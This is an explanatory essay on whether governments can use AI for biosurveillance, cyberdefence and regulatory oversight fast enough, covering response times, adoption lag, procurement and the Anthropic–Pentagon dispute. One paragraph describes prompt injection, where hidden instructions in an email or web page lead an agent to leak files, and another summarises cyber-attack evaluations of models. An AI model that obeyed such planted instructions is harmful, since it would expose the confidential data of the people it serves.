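# Could governments use AI for biosurveillance, cyberdefence and regulatory oversight without being outpaced by threats?

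## What does it mean for a government to be outpaced by a threat?

Governments are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for disease outbreaks, defend public computer networks against intruders and check whether companies obey the law. The same technology also helps those they are trying to stop, such as a criminal group breaking into a ministry's network or a firm hiding what it pours into a river. Whether governments can stay ahead therefore depends on their relative speed, and "outpaced" needs a definition before anyone can argue about the answer.

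In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel released a preliminary report on AI. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that AI capabilities were outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel added that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Bengio was speaking about AI policy as a whole. It is easier to measure whether a particular public body can stop a particular kind of threat before it does serious damage.

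### The three functions

Biosurveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data to detect disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. One task is checking sewage for new viruses. Infected people shed many viruses into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill. A laboratory extracts genetic material from a sample taken at a treatment plant and sequences it as short fragments, which software compares with catalogues of known organisms. Most fragments match bacteria that always live in sewers. AI can help analysts find the few that resemble a dangerous virus, or that match nothing familiar and become more common week by week.

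Cyberdefence is the protection of computer networks, and the data on them, against theft, sabotage and disruption. The task here is to scan government code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. An AI model reads a program's code and suggests places where an outsider could make it misbehave. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, and a programmer then writes a patch, a change that removes it. Governments already do this. The British government ran AI tools against the defences of 18 departments in a pilot called Project Dromos, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*. The American cyber agency uses Mythos, a model from the company Anthropic, for similar work, according to iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code* (2026).

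In regulatory oversight, a public body checks whether companies and others obey the rules, and enforces those rules. One example is choosing which factories to inspect. Suppose an agency is responsible for 10,000 factories and has the staff for 500 visits a year. If it picked at random, it would inspect each factory about once in twenty years on average. A model trained on past inspections, complaints and emissions records can instead rank the factories by how likely each is to be breaking a rule, and the inspectors start at the top of the list.

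### Why the same AI helps both sides

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many different jobs, such as drafting a letter, finding an error in a program and explaining a laboratory procedure. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without anyone spelling out each step. An agent checking a program can open the files, run the code, record what breaks and try something else. Less advanced tools are also useful, and a fairly simple statistical model can rank factories. But frontier models and agents matter most for the race between attackers and defenders, because anyone with access can use them for work that used to require scarce specialists. For example, both sides have to find a flaw in a program before they can exploit or repair it.

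The usual word for such technology is dual-use: useful for both defence and attack, or for both benefit and harm. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give a stark example from chemistry. Researchers took a model that generated candidate drugs and penalised toxic ones, and reversed the objective so that it sought toxicity instead. Within hours they had a list of tens of thousands of candidate poisons, some known and some new. (A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, since someone has to make them and they have to work.)

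A government can therefore make its own problem worse while trying to solve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that work on AI for defence may also speed up offence. Its examples include tools that detect software vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to find a way in, and systems that help a government make sense of large streams of data, which can also be used for surveillance. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more (the offence–defence balance).

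Even with equal access to a tool, defenders may adopt it more slowly than attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI products, while attackers can try something and see whether it works. This is one source of adoption lag, the time between a tool becoming available and a public body using it in its work.

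### The response-time test

Response time is the time a defender needs to detect a threat, decide what to do and carry it out:

response time = detection + decision + action

A government keeps pace with a threat when its response takes less time than the threat needs to cause serious harm. Both times run from the start of the threat, such as the first infection or the moment an attacker learns of a software flaw. Scanning code in advance is attractive mainly because a department can find and patch a flaw before any attacker knows of it, and so before the threat begins.

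The idea comes from computer security. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed it as P > D + R, meaning that protection must delay an attacker (P) for longer than it takes to detect the attack (D) and respond to it (R). In his example of a jewellery shop, the alarm takes about a second to detect a break-in. The police then need 20 seconds to analyse the call, 20 more to contact a car, and between one and four minutes to get the car to the shop, so the robbers count on having two minutes. On that estimate, detection and response take 121 seconds. An instant alarm would shorten this by only one second, but glass that took longer than 121 seconds to break could save the jewels.

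*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns this rule into a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. It opens with a case in which the threat was easy to detect. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the plane and told ground control that he had done so. He flew to Geneva and landed at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

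Both examples treat reaction as a single step. For public bodies, it makes sense to split it into decision and action, because the two can fail for different reasons. Health ministry officials may argue for a week over whether a worrying laboratory result justifies closing anything, or they may decide within an hour and then find that they have no test kits.

A hypothetical case shows how much the division of response time between detection, decision and action matters. A threat takes 14 days to cause serious harm, and the public body takes 4 days to detect it, 6 to decide what to do and 10 to act.

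| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Response time | Under 14 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 4 days | 6 days | 10 days | 20 days | No |
| Detection time halved | 2 days | 6 days | 10 days | 18 days | No |
| Instant detection | 0 days | 6 days | 10 days | 16 days | No |
| Decision and action halved | 4 days | 3 days | 5 days | 12 days | Yes |

Detection takes a fifth of the total time, so halving it saves a tenth, and even instant detection would leave the government two days late. This matters because many of the AI tools on offer are detectors.

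The test simplifies by treating harm as something that happens all at once. That is roughly right for stolen data, since an alarm the day after the theft does not recover the files, but it is wrong for an epidemic, where harm accumulates. If infections double every three days, acting two days sooner means about 37 per cent fewer cumulative infections at the moment of action (2 to the power of −2/3 is about 0.63). An earlier alarm can therefore help a government that would fail the test with or without it.

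A government can also pass by slowing the threat down instead of speeding itself up, as Schwartau's glass illustrates. Dividing a network into separate segments, for example, forces an intruder to break in several times.

Public health has a timetable that resembles the test. Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* sets three limits: seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities, and seven days to complete the early response. The World Health Organization and the World Bank have adopted the target, according to Global Health NOW (2026). The limits are partly based on the speed of the threat. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the developers started from a study of 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019, in which the median was eight days to detection and three to notification, and considered those figures alongside the typical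 incubation periods of pathogens that cause epidemics. But the target is the same for every disease, so a country could meet all three limits and still fail to contain an unusually fast virus, or miss them and contain a slow one. Notification also falls short of a decision, since it only tells the authorities that there is something to decide.

Good figures for any of this are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of data breaches and found 1,795 incidents that involved hacking or malicious software. Only 150 entries gave an exact time to discovery, and only five gave an exact time until data left the victim's systems. Four entries gave both, and in all four the data left before the breach was discovered. This suggests a failed test, but four cases are far too few to generalise from. In public health, the 7-1-7 Alliance notes that fewer published data exist on the timeliness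 of response than on detection and notification.

### What counts as serious harm

The test also depends on where one draws the line for serious harm. Set it at the first infection, and every government fails.

In biosurveillance, a government can sensibly be said to have been outpaced once an outbreak is too large for local measures, such as isolating patients and tracing their contacts, and the remaining options cost much more or are much less effective. A single infection with a new virus is a warning, but it doesn't mean the government has been outpaced, even if the patient dies.

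In cyberdefence, serious harm means that an attacker has stolen sensitive data, stopped a public service or taken control of equipment that people depend on. A flaw alone does not count, and neither, usually, does an intruder first gaining access to a system, if defenders can still remove the intruder before such harm occurs.

In regulatory oversight, serious harm means the injury, illness, financial loss or environmental damage that the rules exist to prevent, on a scale that the regulator cannot easily put right. The response-time test fits this function least well, because there is seldom a single attacker with a plan and a deadline, and the damage may happen over years, as with a leaking storage tank. An agency oversees thousands of companies, of which most probably mean to comply, some are careless, and a few conceal what they do. The agency's two main problems are therefore evasion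 and volume, and a useful measure is how long a typical violation lasts before someone finds and stops it.

### Three ways of falling behind

A government can be outpaced when a threat becomes faster. Suppose attackers used to need a month to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and now need three days. A department that patches in two weeks used to be safe and is now exposed, even though it patches as quickly as before. The remedy is to shorten the slowest step in its response or to slow the attacker down.

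A threat can also become too frequent for the staff to handle, even if each case develops no faster than before. If a team can close 100 reports a week and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After a year it reaches 1,040 reports, and waiting in the queue adds more than ten weeks to the response time for a new report, although nobody is working more slowly.

Better detection can itself cause a government to be outpaced. Jay Gazlay, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that AI tools were uncovering so many weaknesses that they could overwhelm security teams, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. His agency is preparing a platform for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI to sort them as they come in. Gazlay thinks most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", and he needs proof that a flaw matters before he tells anyone to act. If he is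 right, the scarce resource is judgement about which reports deserve attention, and a scanner that produces more reports without ranking them may do more harm than good.

Bengio and colleagues found, in evidence up to December 2025, that AI had mostly sped up or scaled up known methods of cyberattack. They interpreted this cautiously, because a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

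Finally, a threat can change in kind, so that the old detector misses it. It may then go unnoticed indefinitely, until there is some other sign of it, such as a hospital ward filling up. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues explain that conventional screening systems have often relied on similarity to sequences already known to be hazardous. AI can design proteins that do a familiar job with an unfamiliar sequence. In one harmless case they describe, a model produced working versions of an enzyme with as little as 31 per cent of the sequence in common with natural ones. A dangerous function rewritten in this way might pass the screen. Chan and colleagues also note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, so for now the concern is about what the technique might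 later make possible.

AI detectors have a version of this weakness called out-of-distribution failure, in which a model does badly on inputs unlike anything in its training data. The defender then needs a different detector, because doing the same checks faster or with more staff does not help. In biosurveillance, one candidate is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for pathogens chosen in advance.

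Regulators can be outpaced when companies learn to evade their checks. If an agency uses a model to choose which factories to inspect, a manager who works out which records raise a site's ranking can tidy those records without changing what the factory discharges. Even when no one is trying to evade it, the model can miss kinds of violation that inspectors have never looked for, because it learns from the violations they found. An agency can guard against this by choosing some visits at random, though inspectors will then visit many factories where nothing is wrong.

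## Why should governments have their own advanced AI for defence?

A health ministry can pay a company to analyse sewage, and a tax office can leave most of its network security to its software suppliers. The case for governments having their own advanced AI therefore depends on what they would gain beyond an ordinary contract. There are at least five arguments for it, and they do not all support the same kind of AI.

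### What "their own" can mean

A government has its own AI in the weakest sense if its staff know enough to choose between products, test them and decide how to use them, even though the model runs on a company's computers. The government also needs a contract that leaves it in control of use. This control is already contentious in the United States, where the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, filed a court brief in April 2026 defending the government's authority when a supplier tries to limit lawful military use of its product.

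A privately hosted model runs on computers that the government controls, so sensitive data stay there. A department can download an open-weight model or persuade a company to install a closed one, whose parameters the company otherwise keeps to itself. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, comes close to private hosting. According to Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), American agencies can run it in the Microsoft cloud environments they already have. The internet security writer ekr (2026) points out, however, that local models are somewhat safer than hosted ones but may still behave maliciously if an untrusted third party trained them.

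A government has its own AI in the strongest sense when it trains the model itself. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and governments have little of the necessary computing power in secure buildings. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, according to Yusuf Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute. The command's chief data officer knew of no other part of the defence department with as much computing power on classified networks. That same year, companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chip.

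### Capacity in a crisis

Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, discusses the US federal government but thinks much of what she says applies to other democracies. She first argues that AI may cause crises, some of which she expects to arrive faster than usual and be harder to understand. A government working at its normal pace would not keep up. AI tools could help it work faster, for instance by continuously testing government networks for vulnerabilities or scanning markets for early signs of manipulation. But agencies should start acquiring these tools before a crisis, because hiring and vetting specialists, training other staff and updating sensitive systems all take time.

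She adds that if AI improves faster than linearly, a government that stays a fixed time behind will face a widening gap in capability. Suppose capability doubles every year and a government is always one year behind. When the best models score 8 on some scale, the government's models score 4. Two years later the scores are 32 and 16, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 16, although the government still has half the capability of the leaders. Whether this matters depends on the opponent. A tax office needs to stay ahead of criminals, who may also be using last year's model, rather than match the best AI laboratory.

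One objection is that governments would do more good by spending the money on staff and basic systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and several of the most familiar, including a second login check, a network divided into segments and offline backups, need no AI. Faster detection can also be wasted if an organisation is slow to act on it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reviews the months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and concludes that the new models found more vulnerabilities, and found them faster, but that repair did not speed up to match.

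Vaintrob can accept much of this. Her recommendations include better-paid technical staff, simpler procurement and modern data systems, which are mostly the basics the critics want. They disagree about what to buy next, and she does not compare the return on an AI system with that on another ten programmers or epidemiologists, so that part of the objection remains unanswered.

Critics of her paper also doubt that the problem is a lack of competence. They argue that governments lack good rules for AI because they are unwilling to make them, and that no tool will change that. Vaintrob concedes that poor judgement, political polarisation and short-sighted incentives matter too. The objection is weaker for cyberdefence, where a faster tool could help directly because hardly any official wants to leave a known security flaw in a ministry's network. It is stronger for decisions such as closing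 schools or fining a powerful company, where officials may have the evidence and still prefer to wait.

To act quickly in a crisis, a government needs expertise and access it can rely on. Private hosting helps when the work involves patient records or secrets. These needs don't require the state to train a model.

### Keeping companies answerable

Vaintrob's second argument is about power. Companies that use AI well may become much richer, and they can spend the money on lobbying, some of which AI will do. Those that sell AI to the government have a further advantage, because they understand the product better than the officials who buy and oversee it. If a company can produce a thousand pages of compliance documents in an afternoon, a regulator whose staff read them all without AI will soon be unable to supervise it effectively. Vaintrob also worries about the balance of power within government.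 A department that adopts AI early can handle more work and may gradually take over responsibilities from the others without anyone planning it.

But adopting AI might create the dependence she wants to prevent. Officials who rely on a company's model every day have a reason not to restrict it. Critics of the paper compared this with Microsoft Office, which governments would be less likely to ban if it turned out to be dangerous, because so many of their procedures use it. Separately, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI in defence and critical infrastructure introduces weaknesses that adversaries can exploit.

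Vaintrob answers that a government is even more exposed to private influence if it lacks experienced staff or cannot compare alternative products. She suggests preventing extreme concentration in the AI market and separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. These remedies would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because a minister who has to choose between a strict rule and keeping the border system running will feel the pressure no matter which official signed the contract.

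Governments outside the United States that depend on an American company for AI also depend on the US government. In June 2026 the White House placed export controls covering all foreign nationals on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Compliance was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The government lifted the controls in July, as Expert Insights' *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting* reports. Losing a model for even a few weeks could be serious for a European agency that relied on it to monitor a power grid.

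The case for the stronger kinds of ownership is most persuasive here. A model on a ministry's own computers is harder for a supplier or a foreign government to switch off. A model that the state trained contains no company's hidden preferences, though it might contain the state's, which would matter a good deal to anyone the state wanted to watch. The parts of the remedy that most governments can afford are expertise and a choice of suppliers.

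### Adopting gradually now or hastily later

Vaintrob's third argument is that pressure on agencies to automate will probably keep growing, and an agency that has resisted for years may suddenly give in. By then it would have less time for testing and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from. The systems would also be more capable and autonomous, and so more dangerous to install carelessly. An agency that starts now with low-risk tasks can learn while mistakes still do little damage.

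Critics called this speculation, and they found it odd to expect a conspicuous failure to make agencies want more AI. But the failure need not involve AI. If foreign hackers broke into a ministry through outdated defences, the government might well order it to modernise within months. The charge of speculation is harder to answer, because Vaintrob gives no evidence that gradual adoption is safer.

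The arrival of Mythos is a small test of her prediction. It put agencies under renewed pressure to strengthen their defences at short notice, and several senior officials complained they had no clear direction on how to get or use the model, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption, people familiar* (2026). The sudden pressure came, but the first result was delay and confusion, with no sign yet of the reckless rush she feared.

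Vaintrob also describes two scenarios in which governments fail to adopt AI in time. In the first, state capacity collapse, the federal government never adopts AI widely and becomes largely ineffective. Others, such as independent auditors who test AI models or public institutions in countries like the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, would have to take over some of its work. In the second, rushed late adoption, a crisis or a change of priorities leads the government to adopt advanced AI hastily. She proposes that experts outside government prepare for this by forming teams that agencies could borrow in an emergency and by testing tools and simple safeguards in advance. She finds both scenarios worryingly probable but does not estimate the probability of either.

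Her paper includes its own list of ways in which hasty adoption could backfire:

- People with control over a government's AI could use it to reach sensitive data, or build in behaviour that their successors would find hard to change.
- Agencies could accept unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency. In a military setting, an automated process might escalate a conflict.
- Other countries could see American adoption as a threat and hurry to automate in response.

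Unsafely deployed AI agents can leak confidential files. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary email or web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them and send the files out. Mahmood reports that some agencies have delayed or abandoned agents because they lack authoritative guidance on using them securely. His politics differ from those of many people who worry about AI risk, since he wants agencies to be faster and "more lethal" and the United States to win the AI race. Yet he and Vaintrob agree that clear security rules, stricter for dangerous uses than for office work, would make adoption both faster and safer.

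That is a good reply to anyone who treats safety and speed as opposites. It helps less with Vaintrob's own concern that years of uneventful use could make officials careless and eager for more automation than they can manage. An agency can hardly practise with AI without getting used to it. She recommends keeping qualified staff who could step in if an automated system failed, but those staff would be easy to cut from the budget after five years without incident.

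This argument supports building expertise early, and an agency can do that with ordinary commercial products.

### Protection that markets undersupply

Early warning is close to a public good. One person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Suppose a system for detecting outbreaks costs £10 million a year and saves each of 1,000 hospitals and businesses £100,000. The total benefit is £100 million, ten times the cost, but none of them would pay £10 million to save £100,000. Each would also prefer the others to pay, since news of an outbreak will reach everyone. Restricting the warning to subscribers would be self-defeating, because a hospital that missed it could spread the infection to the others.

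The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that individual organisations may invest too little in resilience (society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks) because the benefits are spread so widely. It does not estimate the shortfall. The argument is stronger for biosurveillance than for cyberdefence, where a company gets much of the benefit of protecting itself.

Companies defend themselves, often more capably than governments. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to security technologist Bruce Schneier in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*. Firefox's users benefit from this without any government owning a model. But Mozilla has an obvious interest in securing Firefox, and it is much less clear who has the money and motive to examine the ageing software in a small town's waterworks.

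A more basic problem with the public-goods argument is that when markets supply too little of something, the government can pay for more of it without producing it, as it pays for roads without making its own asphalt. One reply is that some defensive work depends on things that only the state has. AI companies cannot see classified intelligence about threats, and Mahmood argues that only the federal government can coordinate classified assessments across agencies. This justifies expert staff, and private hosting for secret data. The objection still holds for other defensive work, so the public-goods argument supports public funding but only sometimes public ownership.

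Governments can also be tempted to let one another pay, because a warning from one country helps its neighbours. Spending on AI expertise is uneven. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for national security risks, has 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received $30 million in total since its founding in 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute, which wants Congress to give the center more money. The institute puts the funding of the British equivalent at over $330 million. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the British body's societal resilience programme, which studies how people and companies use AI in practice and looks for risks such as financial instability caused by autonomous agents.

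### Using the time before capabilities spread

The last argument begins with falling costs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The computing needed to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As a capability gets cheaper, more people can build it, including people who leave out the safeguards. Controls on developers then have to cover ever smaller groups, until the controls become impractical or oppressive.

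Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. Adaptation can work at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. The company can make this harder by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). It can also train employees to recognise such emails and limit who can open the most sensitive files (defence). Finally, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot be sure which stolen files are real (remedy).

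The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, adds a timetable. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when the capability can be clearly foreseen

Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it sooner, but the buffer's length is uncertain. Open-weight models are between 3 and 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). When Mythos appeared, the security executive Alex Stamos said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight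 models caught up.

Anthropic tried to use that interval by giving selected organisations access to Mythos from 7 April 2026, so that defenders could get ahead before others had similar models, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Two weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main US agency for civilian cyberdefence, still had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It reportedly got full access around 10 June, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*. On Stamos's estimate, about a third of the interval had passed by then.

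By late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a call to action about AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the call to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities out of the wrong hands.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or that several threats may arrive at once, in which case she doesn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also, without warning, make models that are already public much better at hacking. She doesn't claim that defenders mainly need AI, and her examples of what they need include stocks of protective equipment, screening of DNA orders and help for infrastructure companies that have to rework their security. The buffer argument therefore makes a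 strong case for preparing early but a weaker one for spending the money on AI.

Some people reply that defenders with a frontier model can beat attackers with an older one. Bernardi and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, if frontier systems find and fix flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. Toner thinks it will work only to some extent and in some cases. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that defensive AI may be ill-equipped for threats where attackers have a natural advantage, and biological threats may be among them. A better model might design a vaccine sooner, but someone would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

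A reader of Toner's essay asked why countries, if they can coordinate at all, should not slow AI down instead. Toner favours modest delays because they lengthen the buffer, but she objects to permanent control. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons if building one took less uranium every year. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. Delay and preparation are compatible, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) insists that preparation must reinforce AI governance, not replace it.

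The buffer also limits which kinds of AI are useful to a government. A ministry can run its defences locally with an open-weight model on its own computers, which makes it less reliant on central infrastructure, a benefit that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasises. But attackers can download the same model on the same day, so the ministry gets no head start. To get one, it needs early access to a closed model, which has to come from a company unless the ministry can afford to train its own.

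## How do governments get hold of the best AI, and what delays them?

Even if a company offers a government its newest model on the day of release, the government may take months to start using it. Some of the delay comes from ordinary administration, such as security checks and budgets. In 2026, politics added to the delay in the United States, where the Pentagon was in court against Anthropic while other agencies were asking for the company's model.

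### How much AI governments use

In 2025, 41 American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). That was 69 per cent more than in 2024 and about five times the 710 reported in 2023, though clearer reporting instructions probably account for part of the rise. Five large agencies reported over half of the uses, while the 11 small agencies that took part reported 60 between them.

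The count leaves out much of the work that matters for defence. The Pentagon and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and no agency has to list national security or research uses. The count also includes entries that hardly qualify as adopting AI. Some offices listed R and Stata, programming languages that statisticians have used for decades, and some listed the same tool several times. A simple model that ranks factories and an agent that searches code for flaws would each add one to the total, so the total doesn't show how many agencies use frontier models.

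Where agencies gave the stage of a project, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or had not reached deployment. If that share held for the whole inventory, about 1,450 of the 3,600 entries would be in regular use.

### From release to use

Before an American agency can use a new model, it usually has to check the model's security, pay for it, decide which data it may access and find people to run it.

There are two main security checks. First, FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, requires the supplier to submit one large package of evidence at the start. The agency then issues its own authorisation to operate, based on an assessment at a single point in time, and a major change to the system typically triggers another assessment. This process suited software that rarely changed, but an AI company may replace its model several times a year, so an agency can finish checking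 one version just as the next comes out. The FedRAMP 20x reform is meant to speed up the first check, partly by no longer requiring an agency to sponsor each application.

Funding takes even longer, because federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the financial year, according to Brookings. An official who wants funds for the year starting in October 2028 must begin around April 2027, so the plan will be 30 months old when the agency spends the last of the money in September 2029. A central fund for modernising technology is more flexible and has paid for over 60 projects, but applicants must produce detailed multi-year plans, and the fund's legal authority recently lapsed for two months.

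Before asking people whether a tool works, an agency may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers some surveys and forms. Approval can take six to nine months. Brookings gives a duration for only one other hurdle, the budget cycle. Adding the delays together would overstate the total, because an agency can work on several hurdles at once.

Agencies that get access to a model may still hesitate to give it sensitive data. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has access to Anthropic's Mythos but has run only small experiments with it, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Its officials are wary of sending sensitive government data to a powerful model on someone else's servers, and the agency isn't yet using Mythos for the large scans that would make it most valuable.

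Staffing may be the hardest part to speed up. Since 2016 the US government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and fewer than 3 per cent of the advertisements mentioned AI skills. The number mentioning them reached 318 in 2024, but only 160 advertisements for full-time roles did so between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when Brookings published its study. The government also cut its workforce in early 2025, when many of its new AI specialists were still on probation and easy to dismiss, although nobody knows how many of them left.

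Some officials think the pressure to buy is a distraction. Henry Walke, who runs emergency readiness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned in November 2026 against neglecting the workforce for "shiny objects", MeriTalk reports. He said an alarm sometimes starts with a phone call from a doctor. That is a reason to keep experienced people who can interpret such a call, though it doesn't show that the agency should wait for better tools.

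### What a year's delay costs

One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. A government with an adoption lag of twelve months is then three doublings behind, and its tools handle tasks one-eighth as long. If the newest models can do a job that takes a person eight hours, the government's can do a job that takes one hour. In general:

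relative task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

| Adoption lag | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 84% |
| 6 months | 35% | 59% |
| 12 months | 13% | 35% |
| 18 months | 4% | 21% |

Even if progress were half as fast, a year's delay would leave the agency with tools that handle tasks about a third as long as the newest tools can. The budget official has a worse problem, because they have to plan 18 to 30 months ahead. With a four-month doubling time, the models available by then would handle tasks between 23 and 181 times as long as the models the official could try when writing the plan.

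These figures overstate the loss for much government work. An agency that uses AI to sort incoming complaints gains little from a model that can work alone for a day. The lag matters most when an opponent already has the newer tool, as may happen in cyberdefence, or when a long job has many connected steps. A government may also be right to accept some delay if it uses the time to test whether the model leaks files or invents results.

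### Buying, hosting or building

Contractors did some or all of the development for 63 per cent of the roughly 1,600 AI uses for which American agencies said who did the work. The figure rises to 72 per cent for systems in full use, while projects not yet deployed are split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Brookings offers two explanations. Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, so that newer projects are more often in-house, or they may be able to make a prototype but need a company to turn it into something thousands of people can use. Testing these explanations would require following the same projects from year to year, which is difficult because some agencies do not give each project a permanent identifier.

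A government that buys access gets the best models, but the supplier or the supplier's government can change the terms. Hosting an open-weight model avoids much of that risk, but the model will be somewhat behind the frontier. The Singapore Consensus estimates the gap at 3 to 12 months. If that is right, and the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every four months, an agency that installed an open-weight model immediately could use it for tasks about 13 to 60 per cent as long as those the frontier models can handle.

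Open and closed models can be compared more directly on cyber tasks. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, summarises the results. In one test, models had to develop exploits for 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model, but it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

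The second test simulated a company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed it six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would probably see a smaller gap between them and Kimi K3. Attack tests are also only a rough guide to defence, because an agency needs a model that can find a flaw and help repair it, which may not require a finished exploit.

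An agency also needs the hardware to run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would require 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. On those assumptions, the 28 chips that US Central Command bought for its classified work would not be enough. Compressing the model could roughly halve the number needed, but would reduce its quality somewhat.

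The better route depends partly on how slow the agency is. Suppose it takes nine months to approve and install a closed model, but only two to install an open-weight model that is six months behind the frontier. The open-weight model puts the agency eight months behind, one month better than the closed one. If the agency could approve the closed model in two months as well, buying would win by six months. Quicker approval therefore strengthens the case for buying, and an agency that expects to stay slow gives up less by hosting. (The open-weight model needs security checks too, and someone has to maintain it.)

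Almost no government can train a frontier model itself. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. At that rate, if a model costs $300 million to train today, an equally advanced model relative to the frontier would cost between $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion in two years. Agencies can still build their own applications in-house around a model from elsewhere. This gives them control over the records and the interface, but they still depend on the model's supplier.

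### How American agencies got Mythos

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with contract terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to require the phrase "any lawful use" in AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his wording, and it refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

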